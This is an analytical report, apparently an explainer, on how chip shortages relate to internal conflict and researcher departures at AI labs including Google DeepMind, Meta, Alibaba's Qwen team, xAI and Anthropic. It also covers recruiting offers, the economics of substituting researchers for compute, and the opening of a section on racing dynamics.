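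The note is good evidence that the cut happened, because Shazeer wrote it before he had any need to explain leaving. It is much weaker evidence about why he left, because it concerned only one of his teams and he had other reasons to go. Sam Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began. OpenAI was preparing to go public, which could make its employees' equity very valuable, and Google's models had fallen behind.

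Shazeer's first departure makes the cut look more important. He left in 2021 after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, so both times he left soon after the company held back something he was working on. But two departures are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI was also short of chips, although a researcher designing its language models would presumably have better access to them than the Sora team had. The cut probably contributed to his decision, but no public evidence shows that he would have stayed without it.

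### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hassabis and John Jumper had shared in a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold two years earlier. DeepMind confirmed the moves. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that the lab had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini-based projects, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science research, said it had organised projects around grand challenges with concrete goals for nine years, but that "the strategy has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem.

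Earlier in 2026, Google had moved Jumper and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, to Code Strike, a team it assembled to catch up on coding, its most urgent commercial problem. In June, Jumper announced that he was joining Anthropic, and Adler and a third colleague, Alexander Pritzel, were to follow.

A simpler explanation for the breakup is that AlphaFold had done most of what DeepMind built it to do. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the decision was "not surprising", though he added that many related problems remain unsolved. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which puts them before Google's push on coding. DeepMind has given strategic reasons for the breakup and has not said that a lack of chips played any part.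 The case is better evidence that Gemini drew in people than that it deprived AlphaFold of compute.

### August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Dean left after 27 years at Google to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Vinyals and two other veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, went with him.

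In his memo, reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making, that nobody forced him out, and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive.

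Model delays were the more urgent problem for Google. In May it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. Company sources partly blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers who spoke to Nolan also described burnout from 60-hour weeks, the appeal of equity in labs about to go public, and a shift of power from London to Mountain View. Google disputed that power was shifting and said Kavukcuoglu's lab would keep its research autonomy.

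Frustration over chips may have added to Hassabis's wish to leave the job, but it is hard to separate from his interest in science. Someone who cares most about long-term research will resent seeing its chips go to other work, and will probably also tire of managing a chatbot. Stepping down was an odd way to seek more compute for such research, since Pichai's memo put "Frontier AI research" under Kavukcuoglu, along with Gemini.

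Explaining his departure, Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interests. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* reports that he told Wired the idea for the start-up had come together only in the previous few weeks. A long fight over chips therefore seems an unlikely trigger. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power for at least the first year, so Dean will still depend on Google for chips, but as a customer.

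A change of leaders can also change how Google allocates its chips. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Dean's and Vinyals's former staff had reason to expect this after the two men left. Google did not immediately say what would happen to the teams that had been doing research outside Gemini, and some team members feared that commercial work would take over.

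### Did the cloud business win?

Two days after the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the real winner was Google Cloud, which had long fought Gemini over chips (summarised in 博阳, 2026, *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*). It put Google's chance of regaining the lead in AI at practically zero, and reasoned that Gemini's leaders would not have left if they had believed in the next model.

That forecast proved wrong within about two months, when Gemini 4 Argon beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and knowledge work. The new leadership structure can't explain much of that success, since Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4 before the change, and Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the models for over a year. But Argon's success shows how risky it is to infer what people think of a project from their leaving it.

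Even if SemiAnalysis was wrong about Gemini, it could still have been right that Cloud had gained chips. One of Reuters' sources said that senior leaders in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their tensions with DeepMind over TPUs. He had been the lab's main contact with Cloud and had a reputation for understanding commercial needs. Easier relations might mean more chips for customers, or just fewer arguments over an unchanged split of the chips.

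DeepMind's computing needs take precedence over those of Google's other businesses, which forecast theirs from customer demand and existing contracts, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. In the October interview, Pichai said that Google's "ground zero" is investing in the compute it needs to stay at the frontier, and that Cloud is giving up short-term revenue as a result. He didn't say how much. With sales growing 82% a year, Cloud could be giving up a great deal of revenue and still be taking a larger share of Google's chips than before.

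His account is compatible with the researchers' complaints, because "frontier AI development" need not include everything DeepMind's researchers want to do. If Google gives Gemini first claim on chips and must also fulfil its Cloud contracts, researchers who work on neither compete for what is left. Google could therefore protect its lab's share of chips from customer demand and still leave much of the lab short of them.

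Pichai also said that some constraints on AI researchers are good because they inspire creativity and more efficient algorithms. That may well be true for a team that has to train a model with half the chips it asked for, but the benefit is less clear for the people whose projects Google paused in 2024.

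## Do other labs show the same pattern?

Researchers at OpenAI and Google have complained about a lack of chips, but two companies are too few to show that shortages usually lead to conflict. If they do, labs with less computing power per researcher should generally have more conflict. Meta, Alibaba, xAI and Anthropic allow a rough test, because their chip supplies and internal histories differ widely.

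### Compute compared lab by lab

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute available to five labs in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The table gives the central estimates in thousands and the growth calculated from them. Epoch also gives a range for each estimate, which it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

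| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | 1,250–2,190 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | 1,010–2,550 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,720 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,640 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 | 635 | 587–787 | 3.1-fold |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use, but Anthropic's 2025 figure is based mainly on an estimate that its competitor OpenAI gave to investors. Google and Meta don't reveal what share of their chips goes to their labs. For Meta, Epoch assumed a share between 33% and 80%.

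Nobody outside the labs can calculate compute per researcher from these totals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch couldn't use that claim because it doesn't know whom Meta counts as a researcher or whether Meta includes the chips that train and serve finished models.

Total compute doesn't predict conflict well. OpenAI and Google probably had the most chips, and their researchers have made some of the best-documented complaints. Meta and xAI had the fewest and have also been turbulent. Anthropic, in the middle, has had the fewest reports of conflict. But these totals don't show how each lab divides its chips, so each case has to be examined separately.

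### Meta's well-supplied newcomers

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its AI lab shares that compute with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has a strong reason to give them compute. Early in 2025, Meta said most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business.

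In June 2025 Zuckerberg combined Meta's long-standing research group, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), with the company's model and product teams to form Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Fortune (2025) reported from his internal memo. He put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of the whole organisation. Wang also led TBD Lab, a small new group that was to build Meta's largest models.

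*Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) reports that TBD Lab worked in a separate space next to Zuckerberg's office, and that an us-versus-them attitude developed between its highly paid recruits and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. In the main dispute, according to Slashdot's summary of the same New York Times report, chief product officer Chris Cox and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wanted to train the new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with competitors' models first.

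With more chips, Meta could have trained a model for each purpose. But the two sides also disagreed about what the lab was for, and would probably have kept arguing about which model should get the best people. The Times reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to take $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to pay for Wang's team. Meta disputes this, but if it is true, the new lab was gaining resources at another division's expense, so its own shortage can't have been the main problem.

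Some direct evidence of a dispute over compute exists, but it comes from only one former insider. In the August 2025 press report *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, that person said some recruits were frustrated by bureaucracy and by internal competition for resources they had been promised, including computing power. Meta replied that it believed TBD Lab had the most compute per researcher in the industry. Both statements could be true, because a recruit who was promised 2,000 chips and got 1,000 may feel cheated even if nobody elsewhere has more than 500. In that case, the broken promise would cause at least as much of the trouble as the shortage.

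FAIR's most famous scientist, Yann LeCun, left in November 2025. People familiar with the matter said he was uncomfortable taking direction from someone whose background was in data labelling, according to Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026). Futurism reported that he also considered large language models a dead end and wanted to build other kinds of AI. A lab that concentrates on language models will have few chips to spare for that work, but the reported reasons he left are about science and authority, and a larger budget wouldn't have changed who was in charge.

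Meta's largest conflicts in 2026 had little to do with chips. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring and moved another 7,000 employees to new roles, and that staff accused it of surveillance over an internal AI training programme. By June, its Applied AI unit of about 6,500 people was in open revolt because Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). The chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

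Wang himself stayed. In January 2026 people familiar with the matter said he found Zuckerberg's constant oversight stifling. That week Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute, a group that would run infrastructure and report directly to Zuckerberg. But in October the two men appeared together on a podcast to describe how they had come to work together, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). The podcast was a public performance, so it is weak evidence of how well they get on, but it shows that the reported strain hadn't ended the partnership.

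### Qwen's researchers and Alibaba's cloud customers

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, provides the best evidence outside OpenAI and Google that researchers resent chip shortages. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of its Qwen models, resigned on 3 March 2026, according to TechNode (2026). He announced it on X without giving a reason.

About 12 hours later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, held an emergency meeting with the people who build Qwen. Some of them asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers were short of chips and staff, Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the team had long worked with limited resources. He blamed "several historical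 factors" for the difference and said the company was working on a broader plan.

This is stronger evidence than most of what is known about other labs, because the complaints came from people who still worked there and went directly to the executives responsible, one of whom agreed that the shortage was real. Lin had made a similar point two months before he resigned. He told a forum in Beijing that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*.

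It is much less clear that the shortage made Lin leave. Alibaba was reorganising the lab at the time. Since 2025, Lin had been trying to bring together the language, image, video and code teams because he thought this would make training more efficient. Alibaba instead planned to split Qwen by function, into groups such as pre-training and post-training, and merge those groups with other teams. It had also hired Hao Zhou, a researcher from Google DeepMind, and many employees expected him to lead post-training.

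The timing fits the reorganisation better than the chip shortage, since Qwen had been short of chips for years and the new structure was only days old. Lin's next job also fits the reorganisation better. By August he had founded Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai, with money from Tencent, several venture funds and a state fund (Dina, 2026, *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*). A start-up presumably has far fewer chips than Alibaba, but its founder decides how to organise it. The shortage may still have mattered indirectly, if years of it had left the team with little patience for a plan that Alibaba, as its head of personnel admitted, had communicated badly.

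Several colleagues resigned too, including Bowen Yu, who worked on post-training. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* also lists Binyuan Hui, who worked on coding, among those who followed Lin, but Caixin Global (2026) dates his departure to January. If Caixin is right, Hui left before the reorganisation reached its critical point, and one fewer colleague followed Lin than The Decoder reported.

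Alibaba's executives told the meeting that the changes were an expansion and would bring Qwen more resources. The team was small, with a core of slightly more than 100 people, while the equivalent group at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had close to 2,000. Qwen might therefore have had a reasonable number of chips per researcher and still too few to compete, because training a large model takes about the same amount of compute however many people work on it.

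Qwen's shortage has two sources that are hard to separate. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Lin estimated that the United States probably had ten to a hundred times as much computing infrastructure as China, according to ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI '큐원' 프로젝트 리더 하차…AI 경쟁 속 리더 공백 우려*. Alibaba also has to divide the chips it has between researchers and customers. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, would be a useful comparison because it faces the same export controls but doesn't run a large cloud business. Similar grievances among its researchers would point to the national shortage, while their absence would make Alibaba's preference for paying customers look more important.

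Lin also said that working with fewer chips had pushed his team to design algorithms and hardware together, which made its models more efficient. Pichai has made the same argument at Google. The argument is more persuasive from Lin because he had to work under the shortage and had no role in deciding Google's or Alibaba's capital spending.

### xAI had chips it couldn't use well

By a simple count of departures, xAI fits the compute explanation better than any other lab. It had the least compute of the five and lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders. Nine had left by mid-March 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*), and the last two by 28 March (The Next Web, 2026).

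But xAI doesn't seem to have been short of chips in the way Qwen was. The Information reported that it had around 500,000 Nvidia chips, with utilisation of about 11% according to an internal memo. A researcher at a competing lab called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%. At 40%, about 140,000 chips would have done the same work.

Low utilisation doesn't prove that every researcher had enough computing power, because people can wait in a queue while chips reserved by someone else sit idle, as Ai2 found. Still, a lab in that position would gain more from better software and scheduling than from another data centre. Musk was also willing to lease chips out. In May 2026, after the co-founders had left, his company leased Anthropic an entire data centre with more than 220,000 chips, and it later leased another 110,000 to Google. The loss of so many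 researchers may have freed some of that capacity.

The reported conflicts at xAI were about results and Musk. The company's coding tools had fallen behind Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Musk reportedly raised their poor performance at a staff meeting. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* cites a Financial Times report that co-founder Guodong Zhang told colleagues he was leaving because he had been blamed for the coding product. Musk said xAI was "not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations. He described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and said some people are better suited to a company's early stages than its later ones.

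That explanation is convenient for Musk, and it is hard to believe he planned to lose the entire founding team. Toby Pohlen left within weeks of being appointed to lead a project to build an agent meant to do any office job, and xAI reportedly paused the project. SpaceX had also just bought xAI, which may have made it easier for co-founders to leave with valuable shares. All of these explanations could hold even if xAI had no shortage of computing power.

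### Why Anthropic's founders may have stayed

A shortage of compute does not seem to reliably split a lab's leaders. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently been short of compute, yet all seven of its founders are apparently still involved. The seven, all former OpenAI employees, founded the company in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. More than five years later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders" as the members of the company that will hold Anthropic's controlling share.

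Anthropic's founders may have stayed because the compute shortage mostly affected customers, who dealt with usage limits and outages. Most of the company's spending on compute went to training, research and internal use. At Qwen, by Lin's account, customers got most of the compute and researchers went without.

Tom's Hardware calculated that R&D took at least half of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2025 and at least two thirds a year later. Applied to Epoch's central estimate of Anthropic's total compute, those shares give the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100s for R&D at the end of 2025, compared with about 900,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore much closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. This calculation assumes that R&D's share of spending matches its share of the chips.

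Fast growth probably helped as well. Anthropic's compute grew more in 2025 than that of any other lab in Epoch's table, so a team that lost one budget round could expect more chips soon. But OpenAI's compute also grew more than fourfold that year, and its researchers still complained about being refused compute.

The founders' shared history is another plausible reason. They had left one lab together, largely because they distrusted its leaders, so they probably started with more trust in one another and more agreement about what to build than most founding teams. This would help them accept a ranking of projects even when it hurt some of them, but it would help less with the thousands of people they hired later.

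Everyone at Anthropic has a financial reason to stay, since the last funding round before the filing valued the company at $965 billion. The founders also stand to gain unusual power through a joint share that will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them run the company more or less indefinitely, until enough of them leave. But Anthropic won't issue that share until just before its stock goes on sale, so it can't explain why the founders stayed through the earlier years.

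Anthropic's founders are a poor comparison for the OpenAI researchers who complained about compute. Those researchers had to ask executives for it, while the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, who have much less reason to resent budgets they set themselves. A fairer comparison would look at researchers whose requests for compute Anthropic turned down, but nobody has published figures on them.

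Public reports don't appear to describe a dispute over chips at Anthropic like the one at Qwen. There may have been little conflict, or it may have stayed private. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it allocates chips, so outsiders wouldn't notice if one team lost half its share. Employees who expect their shares to become tradable soon also have a good reason not to tell reporters about quarrels.

### What six labs can show

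The table compares these four cases with OpenAI and Google. The last column rates the evidence that a compute shortage caused the conflict, which is often weaker than the evidence of the shortage itself.

| Lab | Sign of shortage | Reported conflict | Best rival explanation | Evidence that compute was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaders refused researchers' requests for chips | Four major splits since 2018 | Distrust of leaders; disputes over control | Strong for some disputes in 2025, weak for the splits of 2020 and 2023 |
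| Google | Paused projects and a cut to a Gemini co-lead's team | Researchers divided over which projects deserve chips | Scientific disagreement; better offers elsewhere | Fairly strong for the disputes, weak for most departures |
| Meta | Recruits said to be competing for compute they were promised | New lab against product leaders; staff revolt in 2026 | Disagreement about the lab's purpose; layoffs and reassignments | Weak: one former insider |
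| Alibaba (Qwen) | An executive acknowledged long-standing limits | Staff challenged executives after their technical lead resigned | Reorganisation of the lab | Strong for the staff's complaints, weak for the resignation |
| xAI | Fewest chips of the five US labs, but poorly used | All eleven co-founders other than Musk left | Failing products; Musk's management | Very weak |
| Anthropic | Told investors that demand exceeded supply | No comparable dispute reported | Shared history, equity, growth or secrecy | None, though private disputes are possible |

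Most of these cases are known because something went wrong and reporters wrote about it, so counting them is misleading. Suppose 40 labs are short of chips and 10 are not, and a fifth of the labs in each group split publicly. Newspapers would report eight splits at labs short of chips and two at the others. A reader might conclude that shortage causes splits, even though the rate is the same in both groups. The real imbalance in the number of labs may be even greater, because nearly every frontier lab says it wants more chips.

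Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. xAI's history is hard to reconcile with the idea that founding teams break up mainly over chips, and Anthropic's founders have stayed together through years of chip shortages. Both cases are consistent with the weaker claim that shortages make existing disagreements worse, which is also the most natural reading of what happened at Qwen.

Alibaba could test that claim better than another set of departures would. Its executives promised Qwen more resources in March 2026, and Wu and two other executives lead a task force he set up to build the company's main models. If the researchers get the extra chips but keep complaining, the reorganisation was probably the larger grievance. If the complaints fade while the new structure remains, chips probably mattered more than the timing of Lin's resignation suggests.

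## How do the contests for researchers and for chips feed each other?

A researcher who can't get enough chips can keep arguing for them or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit. An employee with a good outside offer can argue more forcefully, because managers know the employee may leave if they ignore the argument. AI labs compete hard for one another's researchers, so many people who lose a dispute over chips have such an offer or could get one.

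### How an outside offer moves chips

Take again the lab with ten teams and 40 units of compute, enough for four projects. The leader of an unfunded team gets an offer from a competitor and says she will stay if her project runs. Her project is about as promising as the weakest of the four, so swapping them costs the lab very little, and it keeps someone it would struggle to replace. Most managers would agree to this. But the swap has further effects:

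1. The team that loses its 10 units now has a leader with a grievance and a good reason to look for an outside offer.
2. Other leaders see that the threat worked. Even those who were content start talking to recruiters.
3. If all ten leaders get offers, the lab can still satisfy only four. With enough money it could raise everyone's pay, but it can't give everyone 10 units.
4. Some of the other six leave. Their allies go into the next budget meeting with fewer people on their side, and may lose a decision they would have won before.

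Departures also free some chips, which could calm the remaining teams. But if most of the people who left favoured the same approach, the colleagues who still believe in it are now a smaller minority and have more reason to leave too.

When researchers threaten to leave, labs also end up giving chips to the people other labs want most, who may not have the best projects. Competitors mainly want researchers who can improve language models, and those researchers are already among the first to get chips. A threat to leave is much less effective from someone with an idea that no other lab shares.

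Good evidence shows that labs refuse requests for compute and that researchers then leave. Nobody has publicly shown that a particular team lost chips because of a deal to keep someone else from leaving, so that link is only inferred from the shortage of chips.

### What Google offered Anna Goldie

In the clearest case of a lab using compute as a counter-offer, Google offered Anna Goldie compute to stay, but she left to found Ricursive Intelligence with a DeepMind colleague, Azalia Mirhoseini. The company raised $335 million. According to the Los Angeles Times, Goldie wouldn't say how much compute the company had obtained, but said it was on par with Google's offer.

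If so, the number of chips can't explain her choice. She described the advantage as control, since she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Founders also own a large part of their company, which Google couldn't easily match.

A promise of chips is also less secure than a pay rise. Researchers keep the money they have been paid, but a lab can take back their chips when its next large training run starts, as Google did with some projects in 2024. Andrew Dai said that a start-up that pays for a year of compute knows it will have that compute. The insecurity of a lab's promise is an example of the commitment problem that Milgrom and Roberts described. It suggests that a lab may have to offer more chips than a start-up could provide just to match the start-up's offer.

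The only account of the offer comes from Goldie, who now has a company to promote. But she has no obvious reason to invent an offer that makes Google look generous.

### Thinking Machines loses people to OpenAI

Start-ups lose researchers in the same contest. Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired three members of the start-up's founding team: Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer. Reports the next day said at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

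Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, considered several explanations for the departures, starting with pay. New labs can offer equity that might be worth billions, but Google and Meta let some researchers turn stock into cash within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public within a year or two. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the start-up's staff thought money mattered most, and said some people were getting "insane packages to return to OpenAI".

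The second reason Kahn and Goldman gave for the departures was compute. A lab with few customers can use most of its chips for research, but it may struggle to get enough of them, because established labs buy so many that Nvidia gives them priority. This argument is reasonable, but it is Kahn and Goldman's own, and they didn't quote anyone who left as making it. The former researcher also mentioned frustration about the start-up's product plans, though the company had apparently dealt with that by then. Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, rather than to its head of research, which fits an interest in products better than a search for research chips.

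The two companies also disagreed about how Zoph left. The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, that Murati told staff Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that she fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. If Simo's account is complete, Thinking Machines responded to Zoph's possible departure by firing him rather than making him a better offer. In August 2026 Zoph announced another move, to Google DeepMind, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026).

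### How large were Meta's offers?

Meta sharply raised the pay it offered researchers in the summer of 2025. Sources with direct knowledge of the deals told Wired that Meta's packages reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. The Decoder (2025) reported that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles. SemiAnalysis (2025) put the typical offer for Meta's new team at $200 million over four years and said that some leaders at OpenAI had turned down $1 billion.

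Meta probably did offer a few people more than $100 million over several years, but the typical figure is much less certain. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the reports of $300 million packages false and said others had misrepresented the company's pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that a researcher who joined Meta and executives at a leaked staff meeting disputed Sam Altman's claim about $100 million signing bonuses. A signing bonus is cash for joining, while much of these packages was stock, so Altman could have been wrong about the bonuses even if Wired was right about the totals. *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Ruoming Pang from Apple, one of the best-known recruits, got an offer worth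 tens of millions of dollars a year.

Such sums are small next to what Meta spends on chips. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year. At the $2.25 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, that would rent about 3,800 chips around the clock, or roughly 0.4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Meta's lab had at the end of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that pay for the best researchers was quite small compared with the overall investment in data centres.

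He also used those data centres to recruit. In the same interview, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he said that having the most compute per researcher was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people". A lab that recruits this way has promised some of its chips to new researchers before they arrive. Some of Meta's recruits reportedly had to compete for their share.

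OpenAI responded by raising its own pay. Meta's rivals also hired key employees from Meta and from one another, which pushed pay up further, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported in June that some researchers had turned Meta down and joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that many top researchers at the leading labs already had all the computing capacity they could want. The claim about capacity was too optimistic, since Dai concluded the same summer that he would never get enough at Google.

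### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Paying this much for people makes more sense if good researchers let a lab manage with fewer chips. Economists measure how well two inputs replace each other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the firm can do with the other. At 0, the firm needs them in a fixed proportion.

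Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version fitted this equation, with a separate constant for each company:

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

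The result was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments near the scale of a lab's largest models instead of raw compute. When those models grow tenfold, a realistic test of a new idea may need ten times the compute too. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages still made up a shrinking share of research spending, as would happen if researchers and compute were complements. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

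The two results have very different consequences for a lab short of compute. The second row of the table is illustrative and assumes the lab initially spends the same amount on researchers and research compute.

| | If σ is 2.58 | If σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute becomes 10% dearer relative to researchers | The lab uses about 22% less compute per researcher | The ratio stays the same |
| The lab loses half its research compute | Hiring 62% more researchers makes up for it | No amount of hiring makes up for it |
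| A strong researcher joins | The lab can manage with less compute | The lab has one more person who needs chips |

A chip shortage leads labs to bid for researchers. New recruits need chips to do much useful work, so hiring them intensifies the competition for chips inside the lab.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year suggests a very different ratio. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

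The first estimate is less robust than they suggest. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make researchers and compute weak complements. In the second version, the two are complements in every check.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), to which both economists later contributed, calls their findings "inconclusive". It is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as models get larger. A lab could find out by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

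AI running on labs' chips has started to do some of the researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can, so the human tasks can still limit overall progress. If that is roughly right, a lab could need fewer researchers for some work and still pay enormous sums for the few who do what AI can't. Running the AI would also compete with those researchers' experiments for chips.

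### When leaving keeps the peace

Easy exit can also reduce conflict. Hirschman's book grew out of his observation that Nigeria's railways performed badly but faced little demand for reform (Lowenstein, 2025). The most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard from them. Lowenstein adds that Cuba tolerated some emigration because it made unrest less likely.

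Departures also relieve conflict inside labs. Dai and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google and founded companies to pursue their ideas, and Jerry Tworek left OpenAI after his dispute over continual learning. Their ideas may get a fairer test elsewhere, and the managers who turned them down have fewer arguments to settle.

That relief can be bad for the lab. Hirschman, quoted in Washington Monthly, wrote that those who run a lazy monopoly "may actually have an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for their more awkward critics. A research leader may also be glad to see a persistent critic go, even though frontier labs are not lazy monopolies. If the critic was right about how the lab divides its chips, the lab is less likely to correct the mistake after the critic leaves.

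Very large pay packages can keep researchers at a lab after they have lost the argument over chips, because they would forfeit millions by leaving. They may stay and keep arguing, so a lab that retains people with money alone could have fewer departures but more internal conflict.

When people leave a lab over a conflict, the dispute can also turn into competition for chips. Dario Amodei's group stopped fighting with OpenAI's other leaders when it left to found Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for both chips and researchers.

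## Why might a race lead developers to take less care, and do experiments bear this out?

Many people who study AI think competition between labs is dangerous in itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, and a chance of 10% or less with practical precautions. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

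These figures measure opinions, and the reasoning behind those opinions comes largely from mathematical models of races. The best-known model is simple enough to check by hand.

### How much safety the leader can afford

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has four ingredients:

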